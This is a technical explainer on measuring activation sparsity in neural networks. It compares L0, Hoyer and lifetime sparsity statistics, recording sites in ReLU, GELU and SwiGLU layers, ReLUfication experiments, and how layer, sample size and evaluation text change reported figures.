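# Measuring activation sparsity in neural networks: L0, Hoyer sparsity, kurtosis and dead units

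## What an activation sparsity figure describes

Activation sparsity is how few of a neural network's internal units respond to a given input. If a layer has 1,000 units and only 80 of them output a nonzero value when the network processes a particular word, the layer is sparse on that word. A different 80 may respond to the next word. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski et al., 2025) describes activation sparsity as the tendency of a network's hidden values to include "a significant fraction of zero or near-zero values", in a pattern that changes with the input.

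Researchers often report activation sparsity as one number. *BitSparse* (2026), for instance, gives a mean of 92.73 percent for Nemotron-H-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Such a number depends on which values inside the network the researchers record, what text they use, how small a value must be to count as inactive, and which statistic they compute. Changing any one of these choices can change the number substantially, even for the same network.

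### Units, pre-activations and activations

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a matrix of weights learned in training, and applies a simple nonlinear function, called the activation function, to each resulting number. Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* that without this step, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear transformation.

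Most large language models today are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry one vector per token through a series of blocks. In each block, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer then processes each token's vector separately. Szatkowski and colleagues note that activation sparsity is especially pronounced in the feed-forward layer. This layer also accounts for most of the computation in running the model, unless the text is extremely long.

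In its plain form the feed-forward layer does this to a token's vector $x$:

$$z = W_{\text{in}}\,x + b, \qquad a = \phi(z), \qquad y = W_{\text{out}}\,a$$

The hidden vector has $n$ coordinates, each called a unit (much of the literature says "neuron"). Unit $j$ receives the number $z_j$, its pre-activation, and passes on $a_j = \phi(z_j)$, its activation. The vector $b$ is a learned offset, which many models leave out. Unit $j$ then adds $a_j$ times the $j$-th column of $W_{\text{out}}$ to the output. If $a_j$ is zero, a computer could skip that column without changing the result.

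Four names come up constantly in this literature:

- **ReLU** is $\max(0, z)$, which turns every negative pre-activation into an exact zero.
- **GELU** is $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.
- **SiLU**, also called Swish, is $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.
- **SwiGLU** is a gated layer in which a projection of the input that has gone through SiLU multiplies a second, plain projection.

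*Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) presents GELU as a way to smooth ReLU, and this smoothing makes zeros rare. A pre-activation of −1 becomes 0 under ReLU, about −0.16 under GELU and about −0.27 under SiLU. SiLU is not monotonic, and its output at −3 is about −0.14, which is closer to zero than its output at −1.

The gated layer needs a little more notation:

$$g = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x), \qquad u = W_{\text{up}}\,x, \qquad i = g \odot u, \qquad y = W_{\text{down}}\,i$$

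The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The entries of $g$ are the gate values, those of $u$ are the up values, and those of $i$ are the intermediate values. A unit's pre-activation is its coordinate of $W_{\text{gate}}\,x$. Its activation is its intermediate value, because that is the number $W_{\text{down}}$ multiplies. Notation varies between papers, so it helps to check what each letter means in a paper's formula.

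*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared gated layers with plain ones. After 524,288 training steps, the SwiGLU model reached a held-out log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) of 1.636, against 1.677 for ReLU. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement. A gated layer has three weight matrices where a plain layer has two, so he cut the units per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count equal. A gated model can therefore have a third fewer units than a plain model of the same size, so their sparsity figures can describe different numbers of units.

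### The table of activations

To measure sparsity, a researcher runs the network on a sample of inputs and writes down every unit's activation each time. The result is a table with one row per input (for a language model, usually one row per token) and one column per unit. A very small one appears as a worked example in the AI Safety Foundation's *L0 norm sparsity metric*, a documentation page for software that measures sparsity:

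| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Two units are active on the first input and one on the second, so the average count of active units is 1.5. Dividing by the three units gives an active fraction of 0.5, and one minus that is the sparsity rate, also 0.5. NeuroBench, a benchmark suite for brain-inspired computing, has an *Activation Sparsity* metric that gives the sparsity rate directly, as the number of zeros over all layers, time steps and samples divided by the total number of activations.

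The usual statistics all summarize this table. L0 is the number of active entries in a row. Hoyer sparsity measures, from 0 to 1, how unevenly a row's total magnitude is spread across its units. Kurtosis, computed over a row or a column, is large when a few values lie far from the rest. The dead-unit fraction is the share of columns with no active entry. None of the three units above is dead, but deleting the second input would make unit 2 count as dead, even though the network is unchanged.

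Counting active units and scoring concentration can rank the same activations in opposite orders. For example, a row with activations (5, 5, 0, 0) has fewer nonzeros than one with (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), two against four. But the second row has the higher Hoyer sparsity, about 0.97 against 0.59, because a single unit holds nearly all of the activation. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, lean towards concentration, writing that a sparse representation is intuitively one where a few coefficients hold most of the energy. An engineer who wants to skip multiplications by zero would prefer the first row because it has more zeros.

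The name "L0" can refer to either of two opposite counts. Hurley and Rickard's text defines it as the number of nonzero coefficients, but their summary table lists it as the number of *zeros*, because the table rearranges every measure so that a larger value means a sparser vector. Machine-learning papers count nonzeros, so an L0 of 50 in a layer of 512 units means that 50 are active and 462 are silent. Under the table's convention, 50 would be silent and 462 active.

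### Sparse activations and sparse weights

Activation sparsity is separate from weight sparsity, which describes zeros in the weight matrices. Pruning makes weights sparse by removing connections for every input, whereas the set of zero activations changes with the input. Tasou and colleagues list both kinds of sparsity as ways to save computation, but neither implies the other. A unit with 90 percent of its incoming weights at zero still sums its inputs through the remaining 10 percent, so its pre-activation will generally be nonzero. A ReLU network with no zero weights can still have zero activations in most of its units.

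Weight sparsity and activation sparsity do interact. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which most weights are zero, then looked for the smallest part of each model that could still do a given simple task. These parts were roughly 16 times smaller than in dense models of comparable loss. Raising the weight sparsity also raised the activation sparsity of the residual stream, the running vector that each block reads from and adds to. These activations are different values from the hidden units of a feed-forward layer. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining nonzero weights can each be explained individually. A "sparsity" figure in this line of work may describe only weights.

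### Why researchers report it

Some of the interest in activation sparsity comes from interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network computes by examining its internals. If a unit responds to only a handful of inputs, a researcher has few to look through. Gao and colleagues write that the quality of a model's features "empirically seems closely related to activation sparsity". They are right to be cautious, because a unit can activate rarely and still respond to unrelated inputs.

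Engineers have a more concrete reason to care about sparsity, which is that they can skip the work for every zero activation. According to Szatkowski and colleagues, well-optimised code reduces the compute needed for the affected multiplications roughly in proportion to sparsity. But the code has to locate the zeros before it can skip the work. In a gated layer, computing the gate values takes about a third of the layer's total computation. If 90 percent of them are negligible, the saving is at most 90 percent of the other two thirds, or 60 percent overall. The layer tolerates more zeroing in its intermediate values, but computing them takes over two thirds of the total, so methods that target them usually train a small predictor to guess which units will matter. Sparsity may also save memory. The Nemotron-H figure of 92.73 percent comes from work on storing activations compactly, where consistency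 matters as much as the average. Across 256 evaluation batches, the lowest batch mean was 91.76 percent. That model uses squared ReLU, which produces exact zeros.

Sparsity can also be a symptom of a training problem. If a ReLU unit's weights drift until its pre-activations are always negative, the unit outputs zero for every input and stops learning, which practitioners call the dying ReLU problem. Researchers who train networks on a sequence of tasks therefore track dormant units, those with very low average activation, as a proxy for loss of plasticity, the capacity to keep learning. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports average absolute activations over 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens. In a model with 53 million parameters, more than 95 percent of the units in the eighth layer were dormant. Yet the 12-million-parameter model in the same experiments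 lost the most plasticity, and its performance kept falling after the fifth training cycle even though the number of dormant units stopped rising. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) adds that dormancy mainly captures units with low activity. A rise in the dormant fraction is worth investigating, but the lack of a rise is only weak evidence that a network has kept its plasticity.

### A small network and a large one

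Two networks illustrate the measurement problems. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means it outputs the remainder after dividing their sum by 113 (100 + 20 gives 7). Its feed-forward layer is a plain ReLU layer with 512 units. They trained it on 30 percent of all possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs, and began to answer the unseen pairs correctly only after around 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

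There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and the network gives its answer at a single position, after the equals sign. A researcher can therefore record the complete table of activations, 12,769 rows by 512 columns, without sampling, which is possible for very few networks.

The network is also unusually well understood. It represents numbers as sines and cosines at a few frequencies and adds them with trigonometric identities. For 433 of the 512 units, functions of a single frequency explain over 85 percent of the variation in activation. Such a unit rises and falls in waves across the inputs, so it could be active on a large share of them and still have a clear explanation. Interpretability does not require sparse activations. Nanda and colleagues apply a sparsity statistic, the Gini index, to weight matrices rewritten as sums of waves, and it is easy to mistake this for a measurement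 of activations.

We use Meta's Llama 3 8B as the large network because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its dimensions. The model uses SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) calls the most widely adopted gated variant. DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 also use SwiGLU, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026).

| | Addition modulo 113 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1 | 32 |
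| Feed-forward units per layer | 512 | 14,336 |
| Feed-forward units in total | 512 | 458,752 |
| Feed-forward layer | plain, ReLU | gated, SwiGLU |
| Possible inputs | 12,769 | too many to list |

Llama 3 8B has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 16 billion two-token inputs. Any table of its activations therefore covers only a small sample of the possible inputs, and its values depend on the text chosen.

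An L0 of 100 would be about a fifth of the units in the addition network and 0.7 percent of one layer in Llama 3 8B. Dividing L0 by the number of units corrects for the difference in width but not for the difference in activation function. Llama 3 8B uses SiLU, which gives an exact zero only when the pre-activation is exactly zero, so a strict count of nonzeros is close to the full 14,336 units in each layer on nearly every token.

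## Choosing which values to record under ReLU, GELU and SwiGLU

If Llama 3 8B used ReLU instead of SiLU, the strict count of nonzeros would drop below 14,336 even if the pre-activations stayed the same. A zero from a ReLU unit means only that its pre-activation was zero or negative, and SiLU and GELU units can have pre-activations that are just as negative.

### How each function treats negative numbers

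The three functions behave much alike for large positive pre-activations and differ below zero:

| Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0 | −0.000000006 | −0.015 |
| −4 | 0 | −0.0001 | −0.072 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.046 | −0.238 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.154 | −0.189 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.95 | 1.76 |

GELU has a minimum of about −0.17 at a pre-activation of roughly −0.75, and SiLU has a minimum of about −0.28 near −1.28. As the pre-activation decreases further, both functions rise towards zero but never reach it, although a computer eventually rounds the result to zero.

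Because the curves dip below zero and then return toward it as the input becomes more negative, the size of an activation is a poor guide to how negative the pre-activation was. Under GELU, a unit with a pre-activation of −4 outputs about −0.0001, while a unit at −0.5 outputs about −0.15. A threshold of 0.01 on the absolute value would count only the unit at −0.5 as active, whereas ReLU outputs zero for both.

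Very few GELU or SiLU outputs fall below a threshold small enough to count as zero. Unless the pre-activation is itself almost exactly zero, it must be below about −5.5 for a GELU output to be smaller than 10⁻⁷ in magnitude, and below about −19 for a SiLU output.

### Converting a network from GELU to ReLU

Replacing GELU with ReLU in a trained GELU network is one way to find out how much of the difference in sparsity between GELU and ReLU networks comes from this convention about zeros, and how much comes from the units behaving differently.

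In *Bug or Feature²*, Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) trained three image classifiers with GELU, replaced GELU with ReLU, and then fine-tuned each network for one epoch (one pass through the training data). This procedure, called ReLUfication, lets a network train with a smooth function, which avoids the dying ReLU problem, and still end up with exact zeros.

The simplest network was an MLP, a stack of fully connected layers with 1,024 units each. The MLP and ResNet-18, a convolutional network, both classified the small images of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. MaxViT-Tiny, which combines convolution with attention, classified the larger images of ImageNet-1K. For each network, Shvetsov and colleagues recorded the share of pre-activations below zero. They also recorded post-activation sparsity, their term for the share of activations smaller than 10⁻⁷ in magnitude.

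| Network | Activation function | Accuracy | Negative pre-activations | Post-activation sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | GELU | 51.49% | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| MLP | ReLU, after one epoch | 51.55% | 70.4% | 70.4% |
| ResNet-18 | GELU | 94.03% | 58.3% | 8.0% |
| ResNet-18 | ReLU, after one epoch | 93.05% | 57.7% | 57.8% |
| ResNet-18 | NoisyReLU, after one epoch | 92.31% | 55.3% | 55.5% |
| MaxViT-Tiny | GELU | 70.30% | 70.5% | 1.5% |
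| MaxViT-Tiny | ReLU, after one epoch | 70.15% | 74.0% | 74.0% |

NoisyReLU adds random noise to negative pre-activations during training so that units stuck below zero can keep learning. At test time it is ordinary ReLU.

Replacing GELU with ReLU raised the MLP's measured sparsity from 2.6 to 70.4 percent. Under GELU, 63.2 percent of its pre-activations were already negative, and that share rose by only 7.2 points. So about nine tenths of the increase in sparsity came from ReLU outputting zeros where GELU had output small negative numbers. In MaxViT-Tiny the proportion was about 95 percent. In ResNet-18 the share of negative pre-activations fell slightly while the measured sparsity rose by almost 50 points. Accuracy barely changed in the MLP and MaxViT-Tiny, and ResNet-18 lost about one point with ReLU and 1.7 with NoisyReLU.

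Most of the apparent gap between the two functions therefore comes from counting zeros. Shvetsov and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained GPT-nano, a language model with 124 million parameters, from scratch with each function. With ReLU, 89.0 percent of pre-activations were negative, compared with 89.3 percent with GELU. They attribute such high shares to the weights drifting towards negative values early in training. A researcher who compared only the zeros would probably conclude that the ReLU version is extremely sparse and the GELU version hardly sparse at all.

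ReLU and GELU networks also show real differences in their share of negative pre-activations. When trained from scratch, the MLP had 70.8 percent with ReLU and 63.6 percent with GELU, and MaxViT-Tiny had 79.8 and 70.5 percent. These gaps of seven to nine points are the differences worth explaining, and a researcher can see them only by recording pre-activations.

Shvetsov and colleagues conclude that converting the network to ReLU "barely changes the weights", since the share of negative pre-activations stays about the same. I would not rely on that inference, because different units could turn negative on different inputs while the overall share stayed the same. Their conversion table also gives accuracy only before the swap and after the extra epoch, so it does not show how much the network relied on its small negative outputs when ReLU removed them.

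The ResNet-18 row needs extra care because the same paper elsewhere reports 43.0 percent negative pre-activations for a ResNet with GELU and nearly identical accuracy (94.1 percent), against 58.3 percent here. The paper does not explain the difference. One possible cause is the recording position. ResNet-18 applies batch normalisation between a convolution and its activation function, and this re-centres the values, which can greatly change the share that are negative. Even then, the jump from 8.0 to 57.8 percent would still need the same explanation as in the other networks.

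For a plain GELU layer, it makes sense to record both the pre-activations and the activations. The share of negative pre-activations is the figure to compare with a ReLU network's sparsity rate.

### Gate, up and intermediate values

In a gated layer each unit computes two numbers, and only their product reaches the output. Suppose four units in a SwiGLU layer have the following values on one token:

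| Unit | Gate pre-activation | Gate value | Up value | Intermediate value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.0 | −0.07 | 8.0 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.76 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 3 | −3.0 | −0.14 | 0.9 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 3.0 | 0.52 |

If a value counts as active when its magnitude exceeds 0.2, one of the four units is active by gate value (25 percent), three by up value (75 percent) and two by intermediate value (50 percent). The columns also differ in which units are active. Unit 2 is the only active unit by gate value, but its up value is so small that it contributes little. Unit 1 has a gate value close to zero, but its up value of 8 makes the product −0.58. With a ReLU gate, unit 1's gate value would be exactly zero, so the product would be zero whatever the up value.

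*Prox* tests how well intermediate values identify the units that matter by computing all of them, keeping the largest 30 percent for each token and zeroing the rest. In most of the models it covers, this raised perplexity by less than 3 percent. In the eighth layer of Qwen3-8B, the intermediate values formed a sharp peak around zero, which helps explain why so many can be zeroed with little effect. They are still an imperfect guide, because a unit's contribution to the output also depends on the length of its column. A small intermediate value with a long column can matter more than a larger one with a short column.

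Szatkowski and colleagues compared the recording sites directly. They zeroed the smallest values at one site, in every layer of a model, and looked for the highest share they could remove while keeping at least 99 percent of the original accuracy. They call this share critical sparsity. Here are five of the 13 pretrained models they tested, with the sites running from the input of the layer to its intermediate values:

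| Model | Input | Gate | Up | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 28.5% | 22.8% | 33.0% | 50.2% |
| Gemma3-27B | 50.8% | 53.0% | 42.0% | 74.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.3% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.9% | 37.3% | 43.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 54.1% | 40.2% | 52.5% | 65.7% |

All 13 models tolerated the most zeroing in their intermediate values. The order of the other values varied, but nine models tolerated the least zeroing in their gate values. This is a little surprising, because the SiLU activation function squeezes every negative gate pre-activation into the narrow band between −0.28 and 0, while nothing squeezes the input or up values this way.

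Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that zeroing gate values may become the better option in models larger than about 30 billion parameters. Gemma3-27B fits that suggestion, with 53.0 percent for gate values and 50.8 percent for inputs, but in Qwen2.5-32B the figure for gate values is 14 percentage points lower than the figure for inputs.

The percentages in the input column are also taken over a shorter vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, the input to a feed-forward layer has 4,096 coordinates, while the gate, up and intermediate vectors have 14,336 each. So 28.0 percent of the gate values (about 4,000) is more numbers than 37.3 percent of the inputs (about 1,500).

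These percentages measure how much sparsity a model tolerates, so they should go in a separate column from counts of zeros. In Llama 3.1 8B, 51.9 percent of the values can be set to zero with a small loss in accuracy, but very few of them are zero when the model runs normally.

### Why gate values mislead in a pretrained model

In *SGA-Sparse*, Yin and Li (2026) took pretrained SwiGLU models and kept a fixed number of units per token, chosen by the magnitude of either their gate values or their up values. With 85 percent of the units in Llama 3.2 3B switched off, choosing by up value gave an average accuracy 9.8 points higher than choosing by gate value across eight commonsense reasoning tasks. The advantage became clear once half the units were off.

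Yin and Li explain that ranking by gate value discards units with a small gate value and a large up value, like unit 1 above. But ranking by up value also discards units with a small up value and a large gate value, and the product treats the two factors symmetrically, so this can't be the whole reason one ranking beats the other. I suspect the shape of SiLU accounts for much of the rest. When a unit's gate pre-activation is negative, its gate value is never larger than 0.28 in magnitude, so a strict ranking by gate value discards nearly all such units, however large their up values are. Ranking by up value can keep these units if their up values are large enough.

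Further training can change the ranking of gate and up values. Yin and Li continued training the same model with the selection applied, so that all its weights could adapt to having most units off. At 75 percent sparsity, choosing by gate value started 12.9 points behind and caught up. At 85 percent, it overtook choosing by up value after about 2.5 billion tokens and led by 1.5 points after 10 billion. The finding that gate values are a poor guide therefore applies to models trained without sparsity, which include most of the models a researcher is likely to download.

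I think the intermediate values are the right default for describing how sparse a gated layer is. Gate or up values make sense for estimating how much computation an engineer could skip, because they are available earlier. For comparison with a ReLU network, the closest equivalent is the share of negative gate pre-activations, though this differs from the share of units that contribute nothing.

### When negative values carry information

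Counting every negative pre-activation as "off" can hide meaningful differences among negative values. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* examines one unit in a small transformer language model trained on simple stories, with about 98 percent of its weights at zero. The unit's pre-activations, the inputs to GELU, average −2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.1. The highest, between 3.5 and 3.9, occur on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced", while the lowest, between −7.2 and −6.4, occur mostly on "is" and "are".

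The sign of the pre-activation shows only that this unit detects speech verbs and is off nearly everywhere else. The unit has 86 nonzero input weights, and the paper analyses the 20 with the strongest effects. Three of them push the pre-activation down on words like "thought" and "believed", verbs that often appear where a speech verb might. Others push it down around commas and full stops. Setting negative pre-activations to zero would discard this information about what the unit distinguishes.

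The rest of the network receives the unit's value only after GELU, which turns a pre-activation of −2.0 into −0.046 and anything at −6.4 or below into a number smaller than a billionth in magnitude. The unit's strongest negative responses therefore nearly vanish from its output. GELU shrinks the difference between a typical word and "is" to about 0.05, while the output for a speech verb is about 3.5. The example is a good reason to record pre-activations when studying what a unit detects, but it is weak evidence that the negative *outputs* of such a unit matter.

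Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, provide stronger evidence, because they removed negative values from working models and measured the damage. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, which all have SwiGLU layers. To find units with unusual gate pre-activations, they first rescaled each unit's pre-activations to mean zero and variance one, then measured the Wasserstein distance between the resulting distribution and a bell curve. The units with the largest distances differed from a bell curve mostly in the negative range.

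They then set the negative gate pre-activations of these units to zero and left the positive ones unchanged. Since SiLU of zero is zero, this also sets the intermediate value to zero. Doing this to 2 percent of the units in each layer doubled the perplexity of Llama and Mistral, and 5 percent doubled Qwen's. Doing the same to randomly chosen units did far less harm.

A rise in perplexity could reflect general damage, so as a control, Kong and colleagues applied the same clamp to the most ordinary units, those closest to a bell curve, adding units until perplexity matched the effect of clamping the most unusual 1 percent. For the benchmark tests, the control required clamping 40 percent of the units in Llama, 50 percent in Mistral and 20 percent in Qwen. The tests measured how often a model gives a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Accuracy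 fell sharply when they clamped the unusual 1 percent but stayed largely intact under the control.

On eight benchmarks that do not test grammar, the pattern in Llama reversed. Clamping the unusual 1 percent raised the error rate by about 4 points on average, while clamping the ordinary 40 percent raised it by about 11. The second figure matters for measurement as much as the grammar result does, because it shows that a model can depend on the combined effect of ordinary units' negative values, even though those of any one unit seem to do little.

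This result is compatible with that of the image classifiers that switched to ReLU with almost no loss in performance. Those classifiers were fine-tuned for an epoch after the switch, while Kong and colleagues did no fine-tuning. The networks and tasks also differ, so the comparison is loose. A network may rely on its negative values and still be able to learn to work without them. For a model that has not been retrained, the share of negative gate pre-activations can therefore overstate how much of the layer is idle.

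### What to state with the figure

A sparsity figure needs at least the layer, the position within the layer, and the activation function.

The layer matters because an average over layers can hide exceptions. When Szatkowski and colleagues applied the same cut-off rule throughout Gemma3 and Qwen2.5 models, the middle layers gave similar results, but some early layers differed. A report that averages over layers should list which ones it includes.

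The recording position is the easiest choice to misunderstand because its names are inconsistent. In Pythia, a family of language models with plain GELU layers, the "up projection" is the matrix that produces the pre-activations. In Llama, it belongs to the branch without an activation function, so two researchers who both report recording "the up projection" may have measured different things. Papers also use "activation" for values before or after the function, and the speech-verb example uses it for values before GELU. A formula identifies the recorded values more clearly than a name. In Llama, the options are $W_{\text{gate}}\,x$, $\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)$, $W_{\text{up}}\,x$, and the product that enters $W_{\text{down}}$.

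Readers can tell from the activation function what kind of zero to expect. A one-line label such as "layer 8 of Qwen3-8B, intermediate values, SwiGLU" lets another researcher record the same values.

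## Choosing the inputs and the axis to average over

Two researchers who record the same kind of activation in the same layer can still report different sparsity figures. They may run the network on different text, or one may measure sparsity across units for each input while the other measures it across inputs for each unit.

### Population and lifetime sparsity

Neuroscientists have separate names for the two directions. Population sparsity (they usually write "sparseness") is measured across a row of the activation table and is high when few neurons respond to a given stimulus. Lifetime sparsity is measured down a column and is high when a given neuron responds to few stimuli.

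Two imaginary networks with four units each show how far the two can come apart. In network A, each unit fires on a different input:

| Network A | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In network B, unit 1 fires on everything:

| Network B | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
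|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks have a mean L0 of 1 and an active fraction of 25 percent, but network B has three dead units and network A has none.

Averaging down each column gives a unit's firing frequency, but the mean of these frequencies does not reveal the difference either. In network A every unit is active on 25 percent of the inputs. In network B the frequencies are 100, 0, 0 and 0 percent, which also average to 25. The row averages and the column averages have the same mean in any table, because both means equal the number of active entries divided by the total number of entries. To tell the networks apart, a researcher has to look at how the firing frequencies are distributed over the units.

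A concentration score does separate them. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning*, which applies the score to model neurons for visual motion, gives it as

$$s = \frac{1 - \dfrac{1}{N}\dfrac{\left(\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2}}{1 - \dfrac{1}{N}}$$

where $r_i$ are the responses and $N$ is how many there are. The score is 1 when a single response is nonzero and 0 when all the responses are equal. Along a row, $N$ counts units and $s$ measures population sparsity. Down a column, $N$ counts inputs and $s$ measures lifetime sparsity.

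Every row in both networks contains a single 1, so population sparsity is 1 throughout. The columns of network A also score 1. In network B, unit 1 has four equal responses and scores 0, while the three silent units give 0/0, which is undefined. Network B's average lifetime sparsity therefore depends on how the software handles the silent units. The average is 0 if the software leaves them out and 0.75 if it scores them as perfectly sparse. It is safer to report the silent units separately.

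Some papers use a shorter formula, $1 - E[r]^2/E[r^2]$, where $E$ denotes an average. It omits the division by $1 - 1/N$, so its maximum for four responses is 0.75. *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas* applies this version to units in image-recognition networks over 2,000 images. The maximum is then 0.9995, so the omission hardly matters. It would matter for a layer with few units or a test with few inputs.

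In a brain, lifetime sparsity is easier to measure than population sparsity, because a researcher can record one neuron's responses to many stimuli instead of recording from many neurons. According to *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*, earlier studies inferred population sparsity from lifetime sparsity. The paper's own recordings from the visual cortex of awake monkeys gave comparable values for the two, which gives the inference some support. However, *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* warns that the two correlate surprisingly poorly for some ways of encoding images.

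The auditory cortex of rats partly resembles network B. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* reports that half of the cells showed no significant response to any of the simple sounds tested, while a few responded across the whole frequency range. Only a small fraction of cells responded vigorously to any one tone, even though the responsive cells were broadly tuned. A researcher who saw only the sparse response to each tone might have wrongly guessed that each cell was selective.

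A researcher who studies an artificial network can record every unit at once, and so can compute both kinds of sparsity from the same table of activations instead of inferring one from the other.

### Tokens, sequences and batches

Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, measured how much of a layer comes into use as the sample grows. They trained a six-layer transformer, with 32,768 ReLU units in each feed-forward layer, to predict the next token in C4, a large collection of web text. They then counted three things in each layer:

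- the units with a nonzero activation on a single token, averaged over tokens
- the units with a nonzero activation anywhere in a sequence of 512 tokens
- the units with a nonzero activation anywhere in a batch of 16 sequences, or 8,192 tokens

The table gives these counts as percentages of the layer at the end of training:

| Layer | Per token | Per sequence | Per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
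| 1 | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 58.8% | 71.0% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 73.0% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% |

Layer 0 uses more of its units than layer 5 on an average token, but over a batch layer 5 uses about seven times as many as layer 0. Layer 0 is closer to network B, where a small group of units accounts for most of the activation, and layer 5 is closer to network A.

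Units that fire at least once in a sequence typically fire on far more of its tokens in layer 0 than in layer 5. In layer 0, the median such unit fires on 13.5 percent of the tokens, and the unit at the 90th percentile fires on 94.6 percent. In layer 5, the median is 0.6 percent, or about three tokens in 512, and the 90th percentile is 6.9 percent.

The units that fire in layer 5 are still far from a random selection. If a new random 3 percent of units fired on each token, a given unit would have a $0.97^{512}$ chance of staying silent for a whole sequence, less than one in a million. Nearly every unit would fire somewhere in the sequence, but only 58.0 percent do. Some units must fire much less often than others, or tokens in the same text must tend to activate the same units, and probably both are true.

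Per-token use seems to be almost useless for predicting how much of a layer the batch will use. Wild and Anderson describe the correlation between the two, −0.15, as moderate and negative, but that is too strong a description for six layers, and the rounded percentages in the table give only about −0.05.

The sequence and batch counts can only rise as the sample grows, so they should be reported with the number of tokens sampled. With sixteen times more text, layer 0 rises only from 12.2 to 13.3 percent, which suggests that it has nearly levelled off (most of its unused units switched off during training). Layer 4 rises from 50.7 to 86.1 percent over the same range, and a larger batch might well raise it further.

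These are early results from a small model, and the percentages depend on how it was trained. When Wild and Anderson tried other learning rates, layer 0's per-batch figure ranged from 13.3 to 37.4 percent but was always the lowest in the network.

*Sparsing Law* (Luo, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides newer measurements of how often each unit fires, taken on four kinds of training text in gated models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The distribution of firing frequencies over the whole network looked similar at every model size, but in the first and last layers it varied with size. Wild and Anderson found their sharpest contrast in those layers, so it would be risky to assume the same contrast in a large model.

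Luo and colleagues also computed the average active fraction for each of 71,549 tokens in the vocabulary. Most tokens had a similar fraction in models of different sizes. Part of the difference in active fraction between two texts may therefore come from the tokens they contain.

### How the evaluation text changes the figure

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Song, Han and colleagues (2024), in *ProSparse*, converted SiLU language models to ReLU and continued training with an L1 penalty, an extra cost proportional to the total magnitude of the intermediate values. The penalty pushes the model to use fewer units. They then measured the share of intermediate values equal to zero on different parts of their training data, and did the same for ReluLLaMA, a converted model without the penalty:

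| Text | ReluLLaMA-7B | ProSparse-7B | ProSparse-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 67.2% | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| StarCoder (code) | 66.6% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| UltraChat (dialogue) | 67.9% | 93.7% | 89.9% |
| PAQ (questions and answers) | 67.0% | 97.3% | 85.4% |
| P3 (multiple choice) | 67.4% | 98.3% | 91.0% |
| Full training mixture | 67.0% | 89.3% | 87.9% |

Activation sparsity in ProSparse-7B rises from 84.3 percent on Wikipedia to 98.3 percent on multiple-choice questions. The share of active units therefore falls from 15.7 to 1.7 percent, which means the model uses about nine times as many units on Wikipedia.

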